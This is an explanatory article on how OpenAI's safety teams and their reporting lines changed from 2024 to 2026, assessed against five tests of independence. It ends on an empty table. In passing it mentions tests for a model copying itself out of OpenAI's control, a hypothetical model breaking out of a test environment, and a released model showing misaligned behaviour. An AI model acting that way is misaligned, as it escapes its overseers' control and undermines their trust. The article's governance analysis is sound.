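# How OpenAI's safety work moved under its research and post-training leaders, 2024 to 2026

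## What did OpenAI's safety teams do, and what would make them independent?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models, employs researchers who make those models more capable and other people who study how the models might cause harm and build protections against it. This safety work ranges from long-term research to deciding how a model should word a refusal. After several senior safety staff left in 2024, the company reorganized its safety teams more than once. Each change raised the question of whether people whose findings may delay a model can do their job properly while working for people who want the model finished.

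### One model, from training to release

OpenAI makes a model in two broad stages. The model first learns from a very large amount of data, in initial training. In post-training, staff shape its behaviour and skills before release. Safety staff work at both stages and again at launch. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company published dated notices about it throughout the process. The notices leave out much of the routine work, which OpenAI's job adverts and older documents describe.

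OpenAI's Preparedness function assesses whether a model could cause severe harm, for example through biological or cyber capabilities, and plans safeguards against it. Its rules are the Preparedness Framework. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), committed OpenAI to testing models before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. To see the worst case, testers were to examine both the ordinary model and copies with extra training for a particular misuse. They would then score the model with and without its safeguards, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical.

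With Astra, this testing affected work on the model well before release. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after evaluations from the previous few days, OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI then required its strictest security for Astra work and kept many jobs paused until they met the new standard, moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

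Alignment research tries to make models pursue intended goals and behave as intended. Its concern is what a model might do without any criminal asking. One method is to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on its own internal use of frontier models and on large training runs. Another method is to train on past mistakes. In an advert for a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI describes a team that turns real-world failures into training material so that agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) do not repeat them. The team belongs to Safety Systems, the OpenAI organisation responsible for the safety of models in use, but its members work with the post-training, pre-training and capabilities teams.

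Safety work also includes model policy, which means deciding how models should respond to sensitive requests. For example, a biologist and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question about a pathogen. Policy staff decide where to draw the line between them and sort requests into a taxonomy, which is then used for training data, tests and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* advert.

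Post-training puts these decisions into the model. For example, outside cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws and, given background on a target, draft convincing phishing messages. OpenAI (2023) reported that it then post-trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring. But post-training also makes a model better at coding or mathematics, so safety fixes and capability improvements can compete for the same training run and staff time.

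Before launch, safety evaluators test whether the safeguards work, and program managers track the safety reviews and tables of outstanding risks. Under the process OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards. The SAG reviews evidence about severe risks and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a *Safety overview* (2026) and a system card, the report on risks, tests and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with each launch. OpenAI (2026) amended the card on 22 September to note updated alignment evaluations. Safety Systems also recruits oversight researchers to look for misuse and misalignment in models already in use.

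### The three teams of 2023

In late 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams. Safety Systems already existed. In July OpenAI had added a second team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI reasoned that existing alignment methods depend on people judging a model's output, which they cannot do reliably when the model is far more capable than they are. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They had four years and a promise of 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by that July. In October OpenAI announced the third team, Preparedness, under Aleksander Madry.

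Madry (2023), in a December talk titled *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, divided the teams by who does the harm. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, and Superalignment with bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered the rest, which he described as bad people doing bad things with AI, and how that threat would change over time. The Decoder, a trade publication, instead divided the teams by generation of model, with Safety Systems working on current models and Superalignment on future superhuman ones. Neither scheme fully separates the teams. Preparedness also tested for "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself out of OpenAI's control, and this seems to overlap with the harm from bad AIs that Madry assigned to Superalignment.

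Madry's Preparedness team had no power to stop a model. Under the 2023 framework, it sent a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board. The SAG made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) attributed the veto to the team in its headline but correctly attributed it to the board in its text. The SAG's members came from product and research as well as from the three safety teams. The leadership appointed them and the chair in consultation with the board, and could also make decisions without the SAG. When someone in Madry's audience objected that a body made up only of OpenAI staff had an obvious selection bias, he agreed that groupthink was a danger and said the company also wanted outside input.

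### The end of Superalignment

The three-way division lasted about half a year. In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). On 17 May Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported OpenAI's statement that it would no longer keep Superalignment as a separate team and was integrating the group across its research efforts. OpenAI said the change began "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), which would put it before the two resignations. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI said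 John Schulman, another co-founder, would be the scientific lead for its alignment work. It is fairly safe to infer from the company's statement about integrating the group that the former Superalignment staff now answered to research managers.

Leike's complaint was partly about computing power, which alignment researchers need to train and test large models in most of their important experiments. A few days later Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen unnamed sources familiar with the team's work, that Superalignment had never received anything close to its 20%. It drew a much smaller share from the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or small amounts at first with most of the total arriving in the last year.

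Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer reply signed by both men, Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff through the company, and all three firms argued that safety work does more good there than in a silo. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a seat where decisions get made. The Superalignment record gives each side something. The team was separate, and its co-leader was chief scientist, and by Fortune's account it still did not get its computing power. (Sutskever had largely dropped out of view after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, so his rank may have counted for little by then.)

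### Five tests of independence

A team can be independent in some ways but not others. The list of these ways below is this reference's own, and the later sections use it.

1. **Appointment.** Who chooses, manages and can remove the safety lead? Independence is weaker where that person also has to deliver new models.
2. **Decision.** Who can approve, delay or refuse a training run or a launch? Advice, however good, is a different thing from the formal authority to stop something.
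3. **Board access.** Can safety staff reach the board without going through the managers whose decisions they question?
4. **Resources.** Who controls the number of staff and the supply of computing power, and how easily can they cut either?
5. **Dissent.** Can staff object and keep their jobs?

The list borrows from published work on risk governance, above all from Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. His paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) takes a model that most listed companies use and applies it to AI companies. The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks. At an AI laboratory, that means research leads and, above them, the executive in charge of research or product. The second line, typically risk management and legal staff, helps the first and also monitors and challenges it. Both lines belong to management.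 The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. Many companies also have a chief risk officer, usually abbreviated CRO, with a reporting line to the board's risk committee. At OpenAI, CRO stands for chief research officer, the executive who runs research.

OpenAI's safety teams fit this scheme only loosely. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is first-line work. A Preparedness score that counts against a launch looks more like a second-line challenge. None of the teams described so far is a third line. Schuett advised against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, because their members rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

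Three of the tests (appointment, board access and dissent) have clear counterparts in this literature. The appointment test reflects a standard criticism of the model, which Schuett takes from earlier work on banks: second-line staff are often too close to the people who seek profit and come to share their appetite for risk. The board access test reflects the case for a third line, which is that outside directors work part-time and know mostly what executives tell them, so they need an ally inside the company. For the dissent test, Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, imagines an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in an AI model and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. He proposes that such reports go to internal audit.

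The other two tests require more than the three lines model does. In Schuett's version of that model, a legal team counts as second-line when it has no decision power, so a company could follow the model and still give its safety staff only the right to advise. The resources test comes mainly from what happened to Superalignment.

Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three lines model reduces risk, although 75% of internal auditors in a 2015 survey covering 166 countries said that their organisation followed it. The model is popular, but companies that used it have had scandals, and both facts are only weak evidence about whether it works. Internal audit has a somewhat better record, but senior managers can capture it. It also needs access to secrets that an AI company would rather not share, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025)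 treats the balance between security and independence as one of the main design problems. A company that passed all five tests would have an independent safety staff, but nobody has shown that its models would be safer as a result.

### A problem two days before launch

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on a Thursday. On Tuesday morning, an evaluator finds that the model will answer every part of a request about growing a pathogen if she splits it into harmless-looking steps. She has seen this happen four times, but the safeguards report for the launch doesn't mention the weakness.

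Four times is too few to know whether the weakness is real, so she needs several hundred trials. The first thing that matters here is resources. If her team has its own computing power, she can have an answer by Wednesday. If she has to ask the people preparing the launch for time on machines they share, she may still have only four examples at Wednesday's meeting.

She takes the result to the safety lead, who has to decide how hard to push. Suppose the lead's manager writes the lead's performance review and also has to deliver the model on Thursday. The lead now has a reason to call the finding preliminary, and could do this in good faith. Schuett argues that developers who test their own models may play down a worrying result without noticing. A lead whose manager has no stake in the release date could still judge the finding too weak, but would have less to gain from doing so.

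If the lead does push, the 2023 framework allowed Preparedness to ask the SAG to handle an urgent report at once. The group might well not recommend a delay, since it was told to keep measures as targeted as possible and to treat a pause as a last resort. It might instead propose releasing the model only to trusted customers. The group can only advise. Under the current *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. The evaluator's side therefore has to persuade the leadership to change the plan by Thursday. If the safety lead had the right to decide, the launch team would have to persuade the lead to approve the release, and the model would wait while the evidence stayed unclear.

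If the leadership said no, the board could still reverse the decision, because under the 2023 process the SAG's chair also sent each case to the board. But the leadership appointed the chair, and the chair could send a case only after it reached the group. If the safety lead judged the finding too weak on Tuesday, the directors would not hear about it. An internal auditor with direct access to the directors could alert them on Wednesday, but they work part-time, would have one day to understand a technical dispute, and might prefer to look into it after the launch.

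The evaluator herself can still put her objection in writing, take it to someone above her manager, or let it go. She will probably write the memo if colleagues who objected before her still work at the company. If she expects to lose her job over it, she may only add a line to the test log, and the people deciding on Thursday would not know that anyone had disagreed.

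## How did safety work come together under Lilian Weng in 2024, and what changed when she left?

By the summer of 2024, an OpenAI evaluator with a worrying result would most likely have had to convince Lilian Weng. She joined the company in 2018, after working as a data scientist and software engineer at companies including Facebook, Dropbox and Affirm. She founded and led Safety Systems, which had grown to more than 80 people by November 2024. That year OpenAI also made her a vice president, gave her a seat on a board committee and put her partly in charge of the Preparedness team. Over the same months, most other senior safety staff left or moved to other work.

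### Weng's widening remit

Weng first gained a seat on the Safety and Security Committee, which the board formed in May 2024, the month Superalignment ended, to advise it on critical safety and security decisions. OpenAI named five staff members to sit on it with a group of directors: Weng, Madry, John Schulman (head of alignment science), Matt Knight (head of security) and Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist). The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards before making recommendations to the full board. Weng could now speak to directors without going through her manager, which is what the board access test requires. But Altman also sat on the committee, so she could not question his decisions there without him hearing it.

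In May, three of the five staff members, Weng, Madry and Schulman, ran safety teams. Altman moved Madry to a research project in July, and Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, in August, which left Weng as the only one of the five still running a safety team.

Kaur and Biswas (2024) reported for Reuters that Altman wrote on 23 July that Weng and another executive, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, were taking over Madry's Preparedness team "as part of unifying our safety work". Later accounts tend to mention only one of them. In *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, a profile for Business Insider's 2024 AI Power List, Rafieyan wrote that Weng took over the team. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, wrote in April 2025 that Candela did. Altman's post is consistent with both accounts and doesn't specify which of the two would make the final decision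 on a Preparedness finding. The Information reported that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work. Weng may have set the direction while Candela and Patwardhan ran the team, but that is a guess.

In August OpenAI made Weng vice president of research and safety. Rafieyan described an effort to consolidate the company's safety research under her. A single manager could at least have kept track of the company's safety commitments. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

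It is unclear how much of this was planned. Altman's remark about unifying safety work and the promotion a month later both suggest a plan. But Weng was also gaining responsibilities as the other safety leaders left, and a company with one senior safety manager left would probably have given her the work even without a plan to unify it.

The consolidation was also incomplete, since two teams do not appear in accounts of what Weng ran. Altman created the first, a mission alignment team under the researcher Joshua Achiam, in September. It promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI defines roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work) benefits everyone. OpenAI disbanded the second, its AGI Readiness team, in October when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that part of that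 team's work went to the chief economist.

Weng's wide responsibilities don't prove that she had much influence, either. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had "at a certain point" been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The source is anonymous and gave no dates, and the remark was about Madry's time in charge of Preparedness, before Weng's promotion. But Weng was already running a large safety team for at least part of that time, and the source did not consider her empowered.

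Weng's manager is not publicly known. OpenAI did not name one when it put her on the committee, nor did Altman when he gave her Preparedness, nor did press accounts of her promotion and resignation. Her title suggests that she was part of the research organisation. A weaker hint comes from the Reuters story, in which an OpenAI spokesperson said that Madry would take on a bigger role "within the research organization", as if the head of Preparedness already had some role there. If Weng did belong to research, her manager was probably Bob McGrew, who led it, or Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. This is an inference from job titles, and she may have reported to Altman directly. Her reporting line matters for the appointment test because McGrew and Murati were both responsible for delivering new models.

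### Kokotajlo's estimate

In the same month as Weng's promotion, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI had lost almost half the people working on the dangers of AGI. Kokotajlo was a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products.

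Goldman does not say how Kokotajlo counted. The loss of 14 people is easier to check than either total because she names ten who had left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo would be the eleventh if he counted himself.

The totals depend on who counts as working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff had moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects. It isn't clear whether his 16 includes all of them. If he missed five people who were still there, OpenAI had lost 14 out of 35, or 40%. If he included five whom a stricter judge would leave out, it had lost 14 out of 25, or 56%. He had left OpenAI in April, so he must have learned of the later departures from other people, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there.

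Kokotajlo was not neutral. He had called the race to build AGI reckless, and he thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it. He suspected that his former colleagues had left for similar reasons, but could not speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but did not dispute the count or offer another. The estimate is probably about right about how many long-term safety researchers had left, but it is much weaker evidence about why they left.

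One of his complaints has some support from elsewhere. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what could be published. Two months later, Brundage gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for resigning, according to Obsolete. Both men had left or were leaving when they spoke, but they worked on different things and described the same problem. Their accounts count against OpenAI on the dissent test, though neither said the company had fired anyone for objecting.

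Kokotajlo's count of 16 covered people who worked on future systems that might escape human control, while most of the work of Weng's team of more than 80 concerned models that people were already using or soon would be. Safety staff as a whole could therefore grow while the group he counted shrank. The director Zico Kolter later gave a broader total of about 200 people across Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, model policy and teams focused on investigations, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a 2026 news update on Elon Musk's legal battle with Altman. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness. His total doesn't show how many of the 200 worked on the problems that Kokotajlo had in mind.

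Goldman points out that some of the best methods for stopping today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from researchers worried about AGI. If so, the departures were also a loss for Weng's team, which needed such methods for its safeguards. Some prominent researchers would not have minded the departures. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought that fears of AI as a threat to humanity were overblown and that AGI was decades away.

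### The changes of September 2024

Weng appears to have lost her seat on the Safety and Security Committee in September, based on the announced membership. OpenAI remade it as a committee of independent directors, chaired by Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had joined the board in August. The change that got most attention was Sam Altman's departure from the committee, reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). The directors could now discuss a safety problem without the chief executive in the room, but Weng, the company's most senior safety manager, no longer had a regular place there either.

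On 25 September, Murati, the chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving, as did McGrew, the head of research, and Barret Zoph, the head of post-training. Altman named Achiam to lead mission alignment the same day, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Mark Chen took over research as senior vice president, alongside Pachocki as chief scientist. OpenAI did not appoint another chief technology officer, and in March 2025 it made Chen chief research officer.

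If Weng had reported to McGrew or Murati, she now had a new manager, most likely Chen. There is no account of how she and Chen divided the work, and they had little time to settle this before she resigned just over six weeks later.

### Weng's resignation

Weng announced her departure on 8 November 2024 and gave 15 November as her last day. AiNews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes* quotes her post on X, where she wrote that after seven years she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". She also wrote that she was proud of everyone in Safety Systems and had "extremely high confidence" that the team would continue to thrive.

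Unlike Leike six months earlier, Weng did not complain about safety or computing power when she left. This doesn't tell us much, because people leaving a company often write polite notes whatever they think of it. Nothing she said supports the idea that she left because of September's changes, though the timing invites speculation.

Weng did not say what she would do next. In February 2025 Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, and Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* lists Weng, Schulman and Zoph among her co-founders. WIRED later wrote that Weng had left OpenAI to co-found the lab. She may well have had the plan in November, but she did not give it as her reason for leaving at the time.

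In late July 2026 she left the start-up as well. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that being a co-founder had taken a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. A day after her announcement, OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. The Information reported that she would work on recursive self-improvement, or using AI models to build better ones. The reports describe a research job and do not mention any responsibility for safety teams.

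### What Heidecke inherited

Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems. WIRED wrote in July 2026 that he took over in 2024 after she left, which would put his appointment in the last weeks of that year. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* says he had held the post for two years by July 2026. That figure may be rounded, but if it is exact, he took over in the summer of 2024, when Weng became a vice president, and probably worked under her until November. WIRED's version seems more likely to be right because it is more specific about the order of events.

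Johannes Heidecke does not appear to have inherited Weng's rank of vice president. Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025), a contributor page on a government website dated 26 April, lists him as "Head of Safety Systems" and doesn't mention a vice-presidency. A conference page might leave out a second title, but WIRED and The Next Web also called him head of safety systems when he left, in stories about a reorganisation that made someone else vice president of research and safety. If Heidecke had ever been a vice president, one of them would probably have mentioned it.

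Heidecke did not take over Preparedness with Weng's job either. Candela continued to lead it until the spring of 2025, when, Obsolete reported, he gave up the post and became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. The Next Web lists evaluations for Preparedness among Heidecke's work, along with model alignment and rule-based rewards (training a model by scoring its answers against written rules), but it gives no dates, so he may have taken on the Preparedness work later. OpenAI had apparently abolished Weng's seat on the Safety and Security Committee two months before she left.

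Heidecke therefore started with the team Weng had built but little of what OpenAI had added to her job in 2024. If he had wanted to delay a launch in early 2025, he would have needed Candela's support for any argument based on a Preparedness score, and someone else would have had to take the case to the directors. In August 2024, Weng could have made that argument and taken it to the directors herself, although she had no formal authority to stop a launch either.

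In July 2026, Chen told staff in a memo that Mia Glaese would take on an expanded role as vice president of research and safety, WIRED reported. The Next Web called this "a newly created role", but Business Insider and AiNews had both given Weng's title as vice president of research and safety in 2024. The Next Web's article mentions Weng as Heidecke's predecessor but not as a previous holder of the title.

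The two jobs may still have been quite different. Weng was already head of Safety Systems when she gained a research title, and the teams she is known to have run as vice president did safety work. Glaese, by contrast, came to the title as a research leader who gained responsibility for the safety teams.

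## To whom has the head of Safety Systems reported since Weng?

OpenAI probably put safety under research in March 2026, when Sam Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety teams and they passed to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Press accounts from July mostly date the change to Glaese's promotion that month, when Chen placed Glaese between himself and the head of Safety Systems. The evidence is weaker for earlier dates. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who managed Heidecke during most of his time as head of Safety Systems. The best guess is Altman, based largely on one phrase in a news story.

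### Heidecke's manager before March 2026

Heidecke probably took over Safety Systems in the last weeks of 2024, soon after Chen became head of research. Either Chen or Altman could have managed him. The Singapore Conference on AI lists his title in April 2025 but not his manager, and the July 2026 press accounts of his career don't name his manager for this period.

On 24 March 2025 OpenAI promoted Chen from senior vice president to chief research officer. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman wrote that Chen would "push the frontier in capability and safety" and would integrate research with product development to turn research into products faster. Altman did not mention Heidecke or his team, so the post leaves unclear whether Chen now ran Safety Systems. As head of research, Chen would have been responsible for safety research such as alignment even if the people building safeguards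 worked for someone else.

In the same reshuffle, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took over day-to-day operations, while Altman was to concentrate on "research and product efforts", according to The Verge's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as Sam Altman pivots to technical focus*. This gave Altman more time to supervise technical teams. If he did not already manage Heidecke, this would have been a natural time to start, although nobody seems to have reported that he did.

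A year later, in March 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Altman had "relinquished direct oversight of the company's safety and security teams", which implies that he had it before then. At most companies, a team's leader reports to the executive who directly oversees it, so Heidecke probably reported to Altman by early 2026.

This inference could be wrong. "Direct oversight" is the reporters' wording, not a quotation from Altman, and it doesn't settle whether Heidecke formally reported to him. The reporters might also have used the phrase if Altman met the safety leads every week but Chen wrote their performance reviews. The phrase also doesn't show when the arrangement began.

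In February 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro was joining from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. According to Mint's *Things to move fast*, he wrote that he looked forward to working with Scandinaro "very closely" on changes across the whole company. The remark is only mild evidence that Altman was closely involved, because chief executives often write such things about new staff. It also concerns Preparedness, and Heidecke could have had a different manager.

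Heidecke's rank is slight evidence against him reporting directly to Altman, the chief executive. Weng was a vice president and seems to have outranked him, so if she reported to a research executive, it would be a little odd for him to report to Altman. But her manager is unknown too. Heidecke also possibly began under Chen and moved to Altman during 2025.

How much changed in March 2026 depends on whom Heidecke reported to before then. If he reported to Altman, he lost a direct line to the chief executive. If he formally reported to Chen all along and Altman only took a close interest, he kept the same manager and lost some of Altman's attention. The first seems more likely because of the word "direct", but no memo or official statement has established whom he reported to during the period of about sixteen months from late 2024 to March 2026.

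### Altman gives up safety and security

Altman told staff about the change on Tuesday 24 March 2026. He said it would let him concentrate on raising capital, on supply chains and on "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. He also said that OpenAI would wind down the app for Sora, its video generator, which employees had complained was taking up scarce computing power.

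In the same message, Altman said that OpenAI had completed the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. If he meant initial training, the model still had to go through post-training and launch preparations, which are stages where Safety Systems does much of its work. Heidecke's team would then have started reporting to a different executive shortly before it had to evaluate the model.

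SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026), a sardonic commentary published two days later, reports that Chen took over safety and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took over security. It wrongly gives Chen's title as "Chief Risk Officer", which would have led a reader who trusted it to think that OpenAI had made its safety staff more independent.

The commentary gets Chen's job wrong, so it is not a strong source for who reports to him, but later events support its claim. When OpenAI rearranged the safety teams in July, Chen wrote the memo to staff and put the teams under a vice president of research. This is what one would expect if he was already in charge of the teams, though he might also have written such a memo when he first took them over.

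The evidence on security is better. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report from late September, cited employees who said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. The employees were unnamed and some were critical of the company, but on this point they agreed with what Altman had told staff six months earlier.

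Brockman's job also changed soon afterwards. An organisation chart that The Information updated on 26 March shows him reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. In April he took on OpenAI's product teams while Fidji Simo, the executive who ran them, was on medical leave. She gave up the job in July and he kept the teams. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that CNBC was by then calling him the "new second-in-command". Within a few weeks of taking over security, Brockman was also responsible for getting products to customers. If Stuckey reported to him, security had the same weakness that the appointment test is meant to detect in safety.

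The division between Chen and Brockman also affected problems that involve both safety and security. If a model breaks out of a test environment, for example, safety staff need to work out why it did so, and security staff need to repair the barrier. Before March, Altman apparently oversaw both groups directly. Afterwards, Chen and Brockman could settle such problems between themselves, but if they disagreed, the first person with authority over both was Altman, who had just stepped back from this work.

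The move most likely put Heidecke under the executive in charge of producing the models his team had to check. This made him less independent by the appointment test, though only somewhat, because Altman also wanted new models and was now raising the money to build them. But a chief executive also has to answer for the effects of a safety failure on the whole company, including the legal and political consequences. A head of research has a narrower job, and a delayed model counts more directly against him.

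### Glaese and Jain take over in July

Heidecke worked under the new arrangement for less than four months. On Friday 10 July, Maxwell Zeff reported for WIRED that Heidecke had told staff that week he was leaving. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6, which it said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. That same week, Joshua Achiam, by then chief futurist, told colleagues he was leaving, and Simo stepped down.

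Chen set out the new structure in a memo that WIRED saw. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, then vice president of research and head of alignment, who would become vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, would be interim head of Safety Systems and report to Glaese. The memo and Chen's on-the-record statement to WIRED about the reorganisation make this the best-documented change in the sequence.

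It is less clear which teams Chen meant. Kolter listed several safety groups besides Safety Systems in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Jain's reporting line shows that Safety Systems moved under Glaese, who already headed alignment, but Zeff did not name the other teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, published on 11 July, noted that the company still had a head of Preparedness but did not say whom he now reported to.

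The reasons Chen gave staff were that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", which had greatly shortened the time between releases, and that this had made coordination around safety harder than ever. He added in his statement to WIRED that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

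The coordination problem might arise if Heidecke's evaluators found a weakness that only more training could fix while Glaese's researchers were busy preparing the next model. If Heidecke and Glaese both reported to Chen, only he could decide whose work came first. He might manage that with two launches a year, but with a launch every few weeks and the next model already in training, the disputes would pile up. After July, Glaese could decide without Chen whose work came first.

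This is a reasonable case for having one manager over both groups, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the head of alignment. Heidecke could have coordinated them too. OpenAI may have thought Glaese was the better manager, or wanted someone from research in charge, or already known that Heidecke was leaving. Chen's published remarks don't show which, or what power a "more direct role" in launch decisions would give Jain. She might be able to refuse a launch, or she might only hear about it sooner.

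Chen named Heidecke's interim successor in the same memo, so he must have known by then that Heidecke was going. Zeff wrote that the departure followed the reorganisation, but the introduction to The Next Web's article puts the departure first. Zeff is the better source, since he broke the story and had seen the memo. Still, planning for the reorganisation could easily have overlapped with the conversations about Heidecke's future. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary from July, dates his departure to the end of that month.

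Nobody has published Heidecke's reasons for leaving. He may have left because Chen had put a new manager over his job, which would fit the timing, or he may have decided to leave first and the reorganisation was designed around the vacancy. Chen thanked him for his contributions, as is usual when someone leaves. Gizmodo said the talk of coordination might be a cover for cutting safety procedures to release products faster, but that there was no direct evidence for this.

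Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported a less flattering explanation in August, quoting an unnamed source who saw the recent departures as an overdue clearing out of "underperforming leadership". The article lists the head of safety among those who had left, but it is mainly about business executives such as the chief revenue officer, so the source may not have had Heidecke in mind.

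It is also not certain whom Glaese reports to. Zeff's account of the memo does not name her manager. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* states that she reports to Chen, but that may be an inference from the job titles. It is very likely true, because she was a vice president of research, Chen ran research, and he announced her promotion. There could be a manager between them, but no account mentions one.

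### Why March matters more than July

Accounts of the July reorganisation tend to treat it as the point when safety stopped being separate from research. The Next Web described a restructuring that merged the safety and research teams under one leader. *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), an August report in the Mexican business magazine Expansión, also dates the integration to July. Neither mentions that Altman had given up oversight of safety in March. Engadget wrote in its subheading that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Heidecke's role, but this confuses two jobs. Jain took over his position, and Glaese became Jain's manager.

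The Next Web's article describes July as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead, but it doesn't identify the first. The article discusses the end of Superalignment, but that was 26 months earlier, slightly too early to count. The March 2026 change would fit, though there is no sign that the writer had it in mind.

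Reporters probably missed the March change in who managed Heidecke because no safety leader resigned that month, and these teams usually make the news when people leave. Gizmodo's timeline of OpenAI's safety leadership lists departures and team closures between May 2024 and July 2026, so a change of manager had no obvious place in it. Altman's message also included the closure of the Sora app, which was bigger news for most readers. The closure led Disney to abandon a planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI, according to The Information, citing a person familiar with the situation.

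The July accounts are right that the reporting line changed. From March to July, Heidecke seems to have reported directly to Chen, as Glaese did. If the two disagreed about whether a model needed more work, each could put the case to Chen as an equal. Jain cannot do so as Glaese's equal, because Glaese is her manager. Safety Systems therefore lost its separate line to the chief executive in March, if it had one, and its separate line to the chief research officer in July.

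March matters more than July for the appointment test, because that was when the head of Safety Systems came under an executive whose main job was to produce new models. In July the head of Safety Systems moved further from the top of the company but remained under the same executive.

### The reporting line by date

The table counts each link between a person and their manager as one step, so someone who reports directly to Altman, the chief executive, is one step from him.

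| Date | Safety lead | Manager | Steps to the chief executive | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
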